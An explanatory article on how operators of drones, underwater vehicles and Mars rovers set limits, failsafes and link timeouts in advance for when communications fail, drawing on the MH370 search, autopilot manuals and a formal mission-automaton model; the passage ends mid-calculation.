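# Operational constraints on autonomous robots when communications with their operators fail

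## Why distant operators set limits in advance

An *operational constraint* is a limit that a human sets on a robot's activity, before or during a mission, and that the robot must observe without further contact. It may restrict where the robot goes, how long it stays out, or which steps it may begin without approval. Operators of underwater vehicles, drones and spacecraft rely on these limits because their link to the machine is often slow, low-bandwidth or broken, and a late correction may be useless.

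One example is the search for the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370. In April 2014, searchers sent a US Navy robot submarine, the Bluefin-21, to scan the floor of the Indian Ocean with sonar. According to The New Daily's *Bluefin-21 out of its depth in MH370 search* (2014), the plan allowed 24 hours, with four for the trip down and back, 16 for the sonar work, and four for downloading and analysing the data. The crew would therefore learn what the sonar had picked up only after the vehicle returned. They had programmed it to stay 30 metres above the seabed, Associated Press' *Robotic Sub Aborts First Mission* reported, and it had a depth limit of 4,500 metres. About six hours into the mission, the vehicle entered deeper water and passed that limit, and a built-in safety feature returned it to the surface undamaged. The next day, according to Time, the crew moved the search zone away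 from the deepest water and sent the vehicle down again.

The vehicle's standing instructions to follow the seabed and to stay above 4,500 metres had come into conflict. The people who prepared the vehicle had decided beforehand which took priority, so nobody on the ship had to notice the problem.

The search has since grown. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched about 7,571 square kilometres of seabed in 28 days without finding the wreck, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026). In January it operated three underwater vehicles from one ship and had to recover one early after a fault, according to Malay Mail's *Latest Ocean Infinity sweep maps over 7,200 sq km* (2026). A crew with three vehicles underwater at once has even less chance of steering any of them by hand. Malaysia extended the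 company's contract by another year in June, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026).

### Four ways a link degrades

*Degraded communications* means a link that is delayed, low in bandwidth, intermittent or absent. Each of these conditions limits the operator in a different way.

Delay keeps a distant operator from precisely timing a robot's actions. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message over 10 kilometres takes nearly 7 seconds, and the reply takes just as long. Radio is some 200,000 times faster, but Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a signal takes from 3 to 22 minutes to reach it. On Earth the lags are far shorter, but they can vary. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), who study the remote driving of road vehicles, note that delay can change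 with location, network congestion and weather, so a remote driver cannot simply get used to one fixed lag.

A link with little delay can also carry too little data. Seawater absorbs radio waves over a short distance, and sound, which does get through, carries few bits per second. A vehicle on the deep seabed can send up a short status message but not, in practice, its full sonar record. The operator can then give an order quickly enough but lacks the information to know which order to give.

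An interruption is a temporary loss of the link, sometimes on a predictable schedule. About every 26 months, the Sun comes almost directly between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals, an alignment called solar conjunction. Some signals would still get through, but NASA JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun* (2015) explains that operators stop sending commands because a spacecraft might misinterpret a garbled one, or the command might do harm. For the latest conjunction, NASA planned to suspend commands to all its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*.

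NASA had lost contact with one of those missions, the atmospheric orbiter MAVEN, before the conjunction began. Unlike the conjunction, this outage had no known end date. The team that runs the Curiosity rover photographed the sky along the orbiter's expected path on 16 and 20 December and found nothing. In January, as Mars came out from behind the Sun, NASA resumed its attempts to reach MAVEN (NASA, 2026).

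A robot's on-board software cannot at first distinguish interruption from absence, because it can measure only the time since the last message. Designers therefore choose a *link timeout*, the time a robot waits without contact before it treats the link as lost. *Lost link* is the state in which the robot can no longer receive commands from its operator. The robot's *fallback behaviour* is what it does in that state or when it is about to break a limit, such as holding its position, returning or landing.

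### Moving, then waiting

Under direct control, the operator guides the robot's movements from moment to moment and watches the result. She can react quickly, but needs a fast and stable connection, as Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021) point out in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*. In the 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how delay lengthened a simple handling task, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*. Ferrell (1965) then studied more complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserting a delay between the two halves of a remote manipulator, the master that the operator moves and the slave that copies it.

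Most of the operators independently adopted the same method. They made a movement, stopped, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. Engineers call such a movement *open loop*, because the operator makes it without seeing its effect. The method is sensible because an operator who keeps making corrections based on an outdated image will correct errors she has already fixed, and overshoot.

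It also makes the cost of delay easy to estimate. Call the loop delay D, the time for a command to go out and its result to come back. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay, and the operator has to stop and wait N times, then in simplified form

T ≈ T₀ + N × D

and completion time rises about linearly with delay. Ferrell and Sheridan, writing in IEEE Spectrum (1967), put the loop delay to the Moon at 2.6 seconds, so ten waits add 26 seconds, which an operator might put up with. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds and called it excessive. That figure appears to be the one-way time (light covers about 56 million kilometres in 188 seconds, roughly the distance to Mars at its nearest), which makes their case stronger than they claimed. Ten waits would add more than an hour with Mars at its nearest, and over seven hours with Mars at its farthest.

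Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the finding held for an arm with six degrees of freedom. He delayed the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds by threading one video tape through two recorders. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three moved and waited without being told to. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay hurt performance most where the task required the most precision. Black also noticed that the operators' hands drifted while they waited, and that breathing alone was enough to disturb a fine alignment. The formula doesn't account for these effects.

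Three students are a very small sample, and Black's delay never varied. But the same habit appeared decades later in a study of remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. The researchers had to impose a time limit and pacing to stop it.

Force feedback doesn't make direct control workable over a slow link either. An operator on a fast link works better if she can feel the forces on the remote hand. On a slow link, the delayed force pushes against her hand on the control and makes the whole system unstable, as Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*.

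### Supervisory control

Distance fixes most of D, but a designer can reduce N by letting each command cover more of the task. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this in 1967 under the name *supervisory control*. A human sets goals and limits and intervenes at intervals, while the machine closes the control loop by sensing the results of its own movements and correcting them immediately. In their design, a computer at the remote site makes the routine decisions. The operator sets the machine a sequence of subgoals, adjusts its settings and, if necessary, guides it directly. Her own computer models the remote machine so that she can see at once what a command will probably do.

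They knew of the more ambitious alternative, a fully autonomous robot, but preferred to keep the human for what machines did badly. In one of their examples, a gripper has to move a block across a ten-by-ten grid, and a second block is in the way. A computer that considers every arrangement of the gripper and both blocks faces 2 million states. If the operator first tells it to shift the second block, she splits the problem into two, each with only 20,000 states. Computers have long been able to handle 2 million states easily, but a choice that a human makes early still narrows what the machine must work out later.

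How much control an operator should hand over to the machine depends on the communication delay. Ferrell and Sheridan argued that direct control is quickest when the delay is short, and that as the delay grows, the quickest arrangement leaves more decisions to the machine. They illustrated this with a qualitative curve that was not based on measurements. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, took measurements and found that supervisory control had an advantage both with a 3-second delay and with no delay.

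An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), practised operators could hand parts of a simulated task to automatic routines, but at first this did not reduce the number of commands they gave. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, when bugs made a routine unreliable, operators often called up the display to check that the system was still working. This is a serious problem because operators who can't rely on the machine go back to watching it, which a bad link prevents them from doing.

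### Deciding before the link fails

In Sheridan's later account, the supervisor sends the machine constraints, plans and contingencies as well as goals. Constraints are what the robot must not do while pursuing a goal. With a 3-second delay, a supervisor can still catch most mistakes soon after they happen, and may need few constraints. If she loses contact for a day, she can't, so she has to set any limits before the robot leaves.

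Operators set limits in advance, while they have the information and the time to think. They store each limit in the robot in a form that the on-board software can check against its own clock and sensors. The robot can then apply the limit when its operators are out of reach.

A *mission order* contains the goals, constraints and branches that a human approves and the robot carries out. It may limit where the robot goes by setting a *keep-in zone*, which the robot may not leave, or a *keep-out zone*, which it may not enter. A *geofence* is the enforced boundary of either zone. A *permission gate* is a step that the robot may not begin until a human has approved it. A *run-time monitor* is software on the robot that checks the constraints during the mission and can overrule the planner, the program that chooses the robot's next action. If a goal ends because the robot was about to violate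 a constraint, the outcome is called a *constraint exit* rather than a success or failure. The Bluefin's first dive was close to a constraint exit, but the searchers reported that the vehicle had already passed its limit when it turned back.

Setting limits in advance keeps the operator's authority in force when she can't reach the robot. It also lets other people know something about how the robot will behave, which matters to ship crews and pilots who share the water or airspace with it. And it leaves a record of who decided what. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) argue in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that a well-specified order lets one legally responsible person answer for a mission "without constant communications".

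Limits set in advance cannot supply judgement about events that nobody foresaw. The Bluefin's depth limit protected the vehicle but did not account for what the vehicle was searching for. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sub abandons search for black boxes when ocean proves too deep* reported that the searchers already knew the main wreckage probably lay at the edge of the vehicle's diving range. A person watching live might have turned the vehicle along the slope into shallower water and saved the rest of the dive. But the vehicle had only one programmed response to reaching the limit, and the crew could not make an adjustment until the next day.

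Senft and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. Longer programs tolerate a poor link better, but they give the operator fewer chances to react to surprises, and they require more expertise from the programmer and better sensors on the robot. Their remedy, which works well if the link comes back often enough, is to keep the programs short, so that the operator looks, plans a few steps, lets the robot carry them out and looks again.

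Mars teams don't send commands to their rovers during a conjunction. NASA JPL's *Sun in the Way Will Affect Mars Missions in April* reports that the team running the rover Opportunity prepared almost three weeks of activities and sent them before the April 2013 conjunction. Nobody can foresee everything that might happen to a moving rover in that time, so one answer is to limit what it may do. During the 2017 conjunction, the rovers continued to make observations and measurements but did not drive, according to NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*.

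## The kinds of limits and what each one bounds

The rule that kept the Mars rovers parked in 2017 limited their actions, but most limits in everyday use bound something easier to measure, such as distance, time or battery level. These limits fall into eight broad families, each of which depends on a sensor or a message that can fail.

Autopilot manuals are a good source for these limits because they list every setting an operator can change. One example is PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, which covers an open-source autopilot used mainly on drones. These manuals use "failsafe" to mean a limit together with the fallback behaviour it triggers.

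### Place, time and energy

A spatial limit bounds the robot's position. The simplest geofence in PX4 is a cylinder centred on the drone's home position, with a radius and height that the operator sets in metres. More elaborate fences combine polygons and circles into keep-in and keep-out zones. All of them depend on the drone's estimate of its own position, so if the estimate is 30 metres off, the fence is too. The standard fence also triggers only after the drone has crossed it, so if there is a line the drone must never cross, the operator has to set the fence some distance inside it. The operator may also have to turn the fence on. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists the distance and height limits on the company's X10D drone as off by default.

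A time limit is the most robust of the eight because it needs only a clock, so it still works when the robot doesn't know its position and has lost contact with its operator. PX4 lets an operator set a maximum flight time, counted from takeoff. The drone issues a warning at 90% of that time and starts its return at 100%. The setting is off by default and is meant for regulations that require a mission to end by a certain time. The drone stays in the air past the limit for as long as the trip home takes, so an operator who needs it on the ground by a fixed time has to subtract the length of that trip when setting the limit.

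A time limit can also cover a single phase of a mission. In the scheme Brutzman and colleagues propose, a phase that runs out of time can count as a constraint exit. The robot then takes the branch the human approved for that case, which may differ from the branch for a failure.

An energy limit bounds how far the robot may run down its battery or fuel. PX4 uses three battery levels. In the recommended configuration, the drone warns at the first, returns at the second and lands at the third. These levels are the same at any distance from home, but a quarter of a battery that is ample at 200 metres may be hopeless at 10 kilometres. In the same configuration, the drone therefore also keeps estimating how long it would take to get home, including the climb, the descent and a safety margin. It turns back when its remaining flight time falls to that figure, a point pilots call "bingo fuel".

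The drone can only make this comparison if it has a good estimate of its remaining flight time. When PX4 measures the battery itself, the estimate depends on a capacity that the operator has to enter, since none is set by default. If she forgets, the distance-aware return never triggers and the drone gives no warning of this, so only the percentage limits protect it.

### Vehicle health and navigation accuracy

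A health limit bounds how long a robot may keep operating in a damaged or uncertain state. In 2019, NASA tested small drones in 352 flights over Reno and Corpus Christi. Jung and Nag report in *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency* that operators typically programmed the drones to land by themselves when they had too few GPS satellites in view, for example fewer than six. A satellite count is easy to measure, but the operator wants to bound the position error, which can be large even when the count is high. Between tall buildings, a drone may receive signals from plenty of satellites while reflections corrupt its position estimate.

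PX4 can test for error more directly by comparing two satellite receivers on the same drone. By default, it treats them as inconsistent if they disagree by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. This check doesn't detect an error that is the same in both receivers.

Other health limits apply to the motors, the tilt of the aircraft or the wind speed. PX4 detects a failed motor by comparing the current it draws with the current expected for its command, which works only if someone has calibrated the thresholds for that airframe. The drone does not act on failures that its failure detector finds in flight unless the operator switches that response on. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, which describes the fixed-wing version of a second open-source autopilot, lists motor failures, faulty autopilot software and an aircraft that is about to hit the ground among the things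 the basic failsafe will not detect.

### Limits that involve other people

Traffic limits bound how close the robot comes to other vehicles. In one of its two traffic models, PX4 grades each conflict from low to critical, and the operator chooses a response for each grade. The drone relies on other aircraft to report their own positions, so it can't detect one without a working transmitter.

Permission gates bound how far a mission can go without somebody's consent. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a planned drone delivery service to Hohe See, a wind farm in the German North Sea. A drone must get permission from the wind farm's operator before it enters the wind farm. If the turbine isn't ready for the delivery, the drone waits by flying laps on a preset route.

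A gate opens only when a message arrives, so it stays shut if the link is lost. This protects the turbines and the people working on them, but the drone uses up its reserve while it waits. Gates cause less trouble at the start of a mission, because a drone on the ground can wait indefinitely. PX4, for example, can keep the motors disarmed until an outside system authorises arming.

A limit on permitted tasks bounds what the robot may do in places where it is allowed to be. Some cargo drones check the delivery area before they release a package, so that it doesn't land on anyone. To obey this limit, the drone has to recognise people, which is much harder than checking a clock to obey a time limit. It may injure someone it fails to detect, and it withholds the delivery if it detects people who aren't there. Aid flights have a further difficulty, since the people waiting for supplies may well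 stand in the drop area.

The software can also rule out a task during the flight. Some aircraft take off on rotors and then cruise on wings. If such an aircraft can no longer fly on its wings, perhaps because its forward motor has failed, PX4 switches it to its rotors. Its mission software then stops trying to return to winged flight, unless a pilot orders it or someone restarts the vehicle after landing. This avoids a second failure in the air, but the aircraft continues its mission on rotors alone, with much less range.

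The last kind of limit requires the robot to try to regain contact, which bounds how long a silence lasts. By default, a fixed-wing aircraft running ArduPilot starts to circle soon after it loses the pilot's signal, because turning may help it pick the signal up again. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss mission plans that make an aircraft climb or fly back to the last waypoint where it had a link. Other missions schedule contact in advance, for example by having an underwater vehicle surface at set times.

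The robot must record when it last heard from its operator and, if it is to fly back to where it last had a signal, its location at that time. It may still find no signal there, or create a new danger on the way. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that an aircraft can follow its lost-link procedure exactly and still surprise nearby pilots, who may not know that it has lost its link.

### No fallback behaviour is safe everywhere

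A limit usually comes with a fallback behaviour, and a badly chosen one can do more harm than breaking the limit would have done.

PX4 ranks its fallback behaviours by severity, meaning how drastic they are. A warning ranks near the bottom, followed by holding, returning, landing and stopping the motors. Flight termination ranks highest. It turns off all the controllers and may release a parachute. If two limits trigger at once, the drone takes the more severe action, which isn't always the safer one. For example, landing ranks above returning even when the drone is over a lake, where landing is plainly worse.

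Continuing the mission is the mildest response to a lost link. DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical drone does this by default if it is already carrying out a mission plan. According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, crews who fly it with its "stealth switch" on expect to lose contact. Continuing makes sense if the orders are still valid and the route is still clear, but nobody can call the aircraft back if either has changed.

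Holding position gives the link time to recover, but doing so in the air uses energy, so another limit must eventually end the hold. DeltaQuad warns that if an operator pauses the aircraft with the lost-link trigger disabled and the link then fails for good, the aircraft stays where it is until the low-battery limit takes over. Similarly, Skydio says that the Skydio 2, an older drone, hovers until the battery is low and then lands if its owner has switched off the automatic return. A robot also needs to know its position to hold it. Some of the drones in Jung and Nag's account responded to poor GPS by loitering at a fixed altitude, but they could drift with the wind.

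Returning usually brings the robot closer to its operator's antenna. In the NASA trials, operators tried to reconnect as the drone approached the launch point. But a return needs a position estimate, enough energy and a clear path. The Skydio 2 climbs before it flies home, by default to about 10 metres, which is lower than many trees, and it keeps whatever obstacle-avoidance setting the pilot last chose. The launch point can also be the wrong destination, since a ship that launched a drone an hour ago has probably moved.

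Landing ends the flight quickly and can work with a poorer position estimate than returning needs, but whatever is below the drone may make landing unsafe. When its battery is low, the Skydio 2 starts a landing that the pilot can't cancel, though she can still nudge the drone sideways to avoid obstacles. If the link is also down, she can't steer it away from them.

Underwater vehicles have different choices. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* for small submarines (GCS means ground control station) lets the operator choose between a warning, stopping the motors, holding depth and surfacing. A vehicle that surfaces can use radio and satellite navigation again, but it may come up in front of a ship, and under ice it can't surface at all. Holding depth keeps it away from ships' hulls but leaves it out of contact for longer.

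Shutting down is usually the best option for a ground robot, unless it is on a level crossing, but a drone that shuts down in the air falls. The wind farm concept still allows a deliberate crash into the sea as a last resort, to protect workers and turbines. Nagarajan and colleagues rule out deliberate crashes for drones that carry humanitarian aid, because these drones fly over land where nobody has identified a safe place to crash and the relief effort may need the aircraft again.

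Other people need to know which behaviour the operator has chosen. For the NASA trials, operators had to file contingency plans with the companies that managed the drone traffic. They reported 116 problems, some staged as exercises, but a filed plan was activated in only 33 cases. The drones mostly relied on their built-in responses. A flight director had to relay the news from the operator to the traffic service, and Jung and Nag recommend automating that step.

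When the link comes back, a multirotor drone stays in its fallback mode until the pilot changes it, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. ArduPilot's submarines do the same. This prevents an intermittent link from switching the vehicle back and forth between two behaviours, but it also means an outage only slightly longer than the timeout can end a mission.

### How limits interact

Adding a limit does not always add protection. Suppose an underwater vehicle moves at 1.5 metres per second and stays silent for 40 minutes. With no limits, it could be 3,600 metres from the place where it last reported. A timer that stops it after 20 minutes would cut this to 1,800 metres. A keep-in zone with a radius of 1,000 metres around its last reported position would cut it to 1,000 metres, and the vehicle would need about 11 minutes to get that far. If the zone is already in force, the 20-minute timer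 therefore adds nothing to the bound on position. For a vehicle that starts at the centre of its zone,

farthest distance = the smaller of (radius) and (speed × timer)

and only a timer shorter than about 11 minutes would tighten the bound.

The timer may be worth having anyway. It limits how much energy the vehicle uses and how long its crew has to wait for news. It also keeps working if the vehicle's position estimate drifts, which would make the keep-in zone drift too.

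The result also depends on where the vehicle starts. If it last reported from the edge of the zone, the far side is 2,000 metres away, and a 20-minute timer would stop it 200 metres short. The speed in the formula has to be speed over the ground. With a current of half a metre per second behind it, the vehicle would reach the edge from the centre in just over 8 minutes and, with only the timer to stop it, could travel 2,400 metres.

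Energy limits interact with permission gates in much the same way. Suppose a delivery drone reaches the wind farm's boundary with 30 minutes of flight time left, and needs 5 minutes for the delivery and 18 for the trip home, including its margin. It can circle for 7 minutes while it waits for permission. A rule that allows it to wait for 15 minutes would have no effect, because the energy limit ends the wait first.

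A more dangerous interaction occurs when one fallback behaviour cancels another. ArduPilot warns that this can happen if the operator has set up the radio receiver to keep sending preset commands after it loses the pilot's signal. The autopilot can't distinguish these commands from the pilot's. Suppose the aircraft is far from home with a low battery and has begun an emergency landing. It drops out of radio range, and the receiver sends its preset command to change mode. The mode change cancels the landing, and the aircraft crashes.

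PX4's rule of taking the more severe action is meant for conflicts like this one, but it can also produce results that nobody chose. An operator might set the drone to return if it loses contact with her handheld controller and to land if it loses contact with the ground station. Each setting could be sensible on its own, but if one power failure disables both devices, the drone lands where it is.

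### How long to wait before giving up on the link

Default link timeouts vary widely. ArduPilot uses 5 seconds for multirotor drones and submarines, and its *Rover Failsafes* gives the same figure for ground vehicles. The Skydio X10D waits 10 seconds by default, and the operator can choose anything from 5 to 30. DeltaQuad's default is 60 seconds. In each case the operator can switch the response off. The timers count seconds, but operators often care about distance. In 5 seconds, a rover at walking pace covers about 7 metres, and a drone at 15 metres per second covers 75.

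Developers argued about the drawbacks of short timeouts from early on. When someone proposed the 5-second rule for ArduPilot's multirotor drones, the developer Randy Mackay worried about false alarms. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, Mackay (2014) pointed out that the drone would try to fly home if a user connected a ground station once and then unplugged it. The current version still does this if the operator enables the rule, although a drone that has never been connected to a ground station ignores it.

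An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. A drone flies at 15 metres per second and loses its link ten times per flight, for 20 seconds on average. If an outage lasts longer than the link timeout, the drone goes home and the flight counts as aborted. Assume that the outages are independent and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Most are then short and a few are long, and an outage that has already lasted a minute is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. The chance that a given outage outlasts the timeout is

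P(outage > timeout) = exp(−timeout / mean)

With a 20-second timeout, the chance that an outage outlasts the timeout is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The flight succeeds only if all ten outages end in time, which has a chance of (1 − 0.37)¹⁰, or about 1%, so about 99% of flights abort. With a 60-second timeout, the chance for each outage falls to exp(−3), or about 0.05, and about 40% of flights abort. But the drone may then fly 900 metres without supervision before it reacts, instead of 300.

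| Link timeout | Unsupervised flight before the drone reacts | Flights aborted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 75 m | over 99.9% |
| 10 s | 150 m | over 99.9% |
| 20 s | 300 m | 99% |
| 30 s | 450 m | 92% |
| 60 s | 900 m | 40% |
| 90 s | 1,350 m | 11% |
| 120 s | 1,800 m | 2% |

Once aborted flights are rare, making them ten times rarer means adding 46 seconds to the timeout (20 × ln 10), or about 690 metres of flight. The abort rate depends on the ratio of the timeout to the average outage, so the first rows don't show that short defaults are a mistake. On a link whose outages average one second, a 5-second timeout would abort only about 6.5% of flights.

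The distances in the table also exclude any travel after the fallback behaviour begins, but a drone flying home without a link is still unsupervised. The flight home from 5 kilometres away takes more than 5 minutes.

An operator can ease the trade-off by dividing the response into two stages. PX4 by default holds the drone in place for a set delay before it acts on most limits. Fixed-wing aircraft running ArduPilot circle first, resume what they were doing if the signal comes back, and return only if the silence continues. Suppose the drone in the illustration stops after 20 seconds of silence, hovers, carries on if the link recovers, and goes home after 60. Ignoring the distance it needs to stop, it covers at most 300 metres before it halts, and still only 40% of flights abort. It spends about an extra minute per flight hovering on average, which is worthwhile for a multirotor drone in open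 air with some battery to spare. Where hovering isn't safe, the operator still faces the original trade-off.

The formula assumes that outages are independent, but real ones often cluster. Suppose nine flights in ten have no outages and the tenth passes through a bad area and has a hundred. The average is still ten per flight, but only about 10% of flights abort. An operator who knew only the average would choose a 60-second timeout over a 20-second one and gain almost nothing, because the flight through the bad area aborts either way.

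Outages in quick succession cause the opposite problem, because each message that gets through resets the timer. If the link fails ten times for 50 seconds each time, with a single message between failures, a 60-second timeout never triggers, and the drone flies about 7.5 kilometres with hardly any supervision. The timeout limits only the length of each gap, so an operator would need a second timer that adds the gaps together to limit the total.

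The formula also assumes that an outage will end whatever the drone does. But a building between the drone and its operator is a common cause of lost links in cities. A drone that hovers behind the building stays cut off, while one that flies on for another 100 metres might reconnect. In such places, holding makes outages longer, and the two-stage response loses much of its advantage.

If somebody blocks the link on purpose, the outages last as long as that person can keep them going, so no fixed distribution describes them. A longer timeout may then save no missions, while every extra second still adds 15 metres of unsupervised flight. An outsider can also trigger the fallback behaviour, so the operator has to consider who would benefit if the drone landed or turned back. An outsider gains less by blocking the link to an aircraft that continues its mission, as the Evo Tactical does, but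 then the aircraft's own operator can't stop it either.

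## Formal models of mission orders with constraints

Most autopilot settings apply to a whole flight, and an operator may learn how two of them interact only when both trigger at once. A mission order can instead tie each limit to particular goals and give the robot a next step for every way a goal can end. If the operator writes the order precisely enough, she can also work out before launch how the limits interact.

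Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee, of the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School in California, have built a formal method around this idea, which they present in the journal article *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They are mainly concerned with naval robots, some of them armed, but the example they work through is a survey. A draft of the article from January 2017, which the project page, Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, lists among the group's papers, gives an imaginary underwater vehicle five goals:

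| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample from Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The vehicle also has to observe six limits:

1. Its navigation must stay accurate "within acceptable limits".
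2. All its safety equipment must work.
3. All its mission systems must work.
4. It must stay at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 metres deep.
5. It must be able to detect vessels on the surface within 5,000 metres.
6. It must stay at least 1,000 metres away from any surface vessel it detects.

Limits 1, 2 and 5 apply to the whole mission, limit 3 only to Goals 1 to 3, and limit 4 only to Goals 1 to 4. So a broken sampler doesn't stop the vehicle from coming home. On the way home, though, limit 4 no longer keeps it from crossing a shipping lane near the surface.

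A robot can't apply Limit 1 yet because "acceptable" isn't a number. In the paper's approach, every limit should be clearly true or false, so someone has to choose a figure, such as 50 metres of position error.

### A separate exit for constraints

The draft acknowledges that two exits per goal would be enough in principle. An operator could count an impending breach as a failure, and the robot would still stop in time, but it might then do the wrong thing. If the vehicle searches Area A and finds nothing, the failure branch sensibly sends it to Area B. But if its search sonar breaks down, limit 3 ends the search of Area A and would end the search of Area B as well. In the draft's sample runs, a constraint exit from Goal 1 leads straight to the rendezvous, which limit 3 doesn't cover and which the vehicle may still be able to reach.

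A separate exit also makes the log more useful. If the log records only that Goal 1 failed, the crew can't tell whether Area A was empty or the vehicle never finished searching it.

The group's definitions of the outcomes have varied. The draft treats a goal that runs out of time as a failure. In their 2017 position paper, Brutzman and colleagues counted a timeout as a constraint exit, along with cases in which the robot can't determine whether it has succeeded. If the search of Area A ran out of time, the vehicle would go on to Area B under the draft's rule and to the rendezvous under the 2017 rule. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) narrows failure further, to final outcomes, so a goal is still under way if an engine doesn't start at the first attempt.

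A single constraint exit is still coarse, because it doesn't show which limit was involved. A passing ship may be gone in 20 minutes, while a failed leak detector won't recover, but both send the vehicle to the rendezvous. The vocabulary is designed to let later users divide the outcomes more finely. With one exit per limit, each goal could have up to eight exits, and the operator would have to choose up to 40 next steps instead of 15.

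After a constraint exit, the robot can also ask a person what to do next. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical robot following a submarine that enters a protected marine reserve. The robot either gives up the mission or refers the question to a commander. As with any permission gate, the order needs a branch for when the link is down.

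### From submarine crew to automaton

The group's control software follows the Rational Behavior Model, a 1993 scheme that divides the work as a submarine's crew does. The Execution Level corresponds to the sailors who work the rudder and diving planes, and it must react in real time. The Tactical Level corresponds to the watch officers. It runs behaviours such as holding a course, avoiding obstacles or searching an area, and it maintains the robot's model of its surroundings. The Strategic Level corresponds to the commanding officer. It handles only goals and their outcomes, and does not represent continuous time or space. It starts a behaviour and waits for one of three results: success, failure or constraint.

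This arrangement puts all the work of noticing a breach on the Tactical Level. The top level merely looks up what comes next.

The authors describe the top level mathematically as a *Mission Execution Automaton*:

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

In the search-and-sample mission, the symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the finite set of states the mission can be in. Here there are seven, one for each goal plus "complete" and "abort".
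- Γᵢ is the set of commands that the automaton can send to the Tactical Level, such as "search Area A".
- Γᵣ is the set of answers that can come back, namely succeed, fail and constraint.
- b is a blank command in Γᵢ. It starts no behaviour, so no answer comes back and the automaton stops where it is.
- δ is the transition function, (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q. It takes the current state, unless that state is final, together with the latest answer, and gives the next state. For example, δ(1, fail) = 3. Five goals with three answers each make 15 entries.
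- γ is a function from Q to Γᵢ that gives the command for each state, so γ(1) is "search Area A".
- q₀ is the starting state, Goal 1.
- F is the set of final states, "complete" and "abort".

The extended model represents limits with a set of constraints C and a function τ, which gives the constraints that apply in each state. For Goal 5, τ includes limits 1, 2 and 5 but leaves out 3 and 4. Each command must then include its own limits.

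In one of the draft's simulated runs, the automaton starts in state 1 and orders the search of Area A. The answer is "constraint", and δ(1, constraint) = 4, so it orders the rendezvous. The rendezvous succeeds, and δ(4, succeed) = 5, so the vehicle sets off for the recovery position. Then another constraint exit occurs, and the run ends because δ(5, constraint) = abort and "abort" is a final state.

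A second run, with three constraint exits in a row, exposes a weakness in the order. Suppose the vehicle's position estimate drifts past the tolerance during the first search and doesn't recover. Limit 1 applies throughout, so it ends the search, then ends the rendezvous and the trip home almost as soon as each begins. The mission aborts within moments, without the vehicle ever turning for home. The five goals don't specify what the vehicle physically does when it aborts, such as surfacing or stopping its motors, although that is the most important instruction after a navigation fault. An operator who rehearsed this run could allow a larger position error on the way home or write a fallback behaviour for the abort.

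The paper presents its automaton as a generalisation of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The automaton replaces the tape with any outside agent, human or robot, that can answer in a fixed vocabulary. This shows that the scheme could express any mission that a computer could run. But a Turing machine gets its power from loops and unlimited memory, and the paper recommends using neither at the top level of a mission that people need to test in full, which leaves an ordinary flow chart with a finite number of paths.

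### What an operator can rehearse, and what she can't

A person rehearses a mission by taking the robot's place. The program presents a goal, she types whether it succeeded, failed or hit a constraint, and the program presents the next one. The top level receives the same three possible answers from a person as from the robot, so the rehearsal tests the actual mission logic rather than a simplified copy. In the draft's version, the engine takes 14 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and the mission takes another 28.

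The number of possible runs is easy to count backwards from the end. Let N(g) be the number of different ways the mission can unfold from goal g. It is the sum of the counts for the states that g's exits lead to, and a final state counts as one. With success and failure only,

N(5) = 2, N(4) = 4, N(3) = 8, N(2) = 8 + 2 = 10, N(1) = 10 + 8 = 18

The sample runs show where the constraint exits from Goals 1, 4 and 5 lead. If those from Goals 2 and 3 also lead to the rendezvous, the counts become

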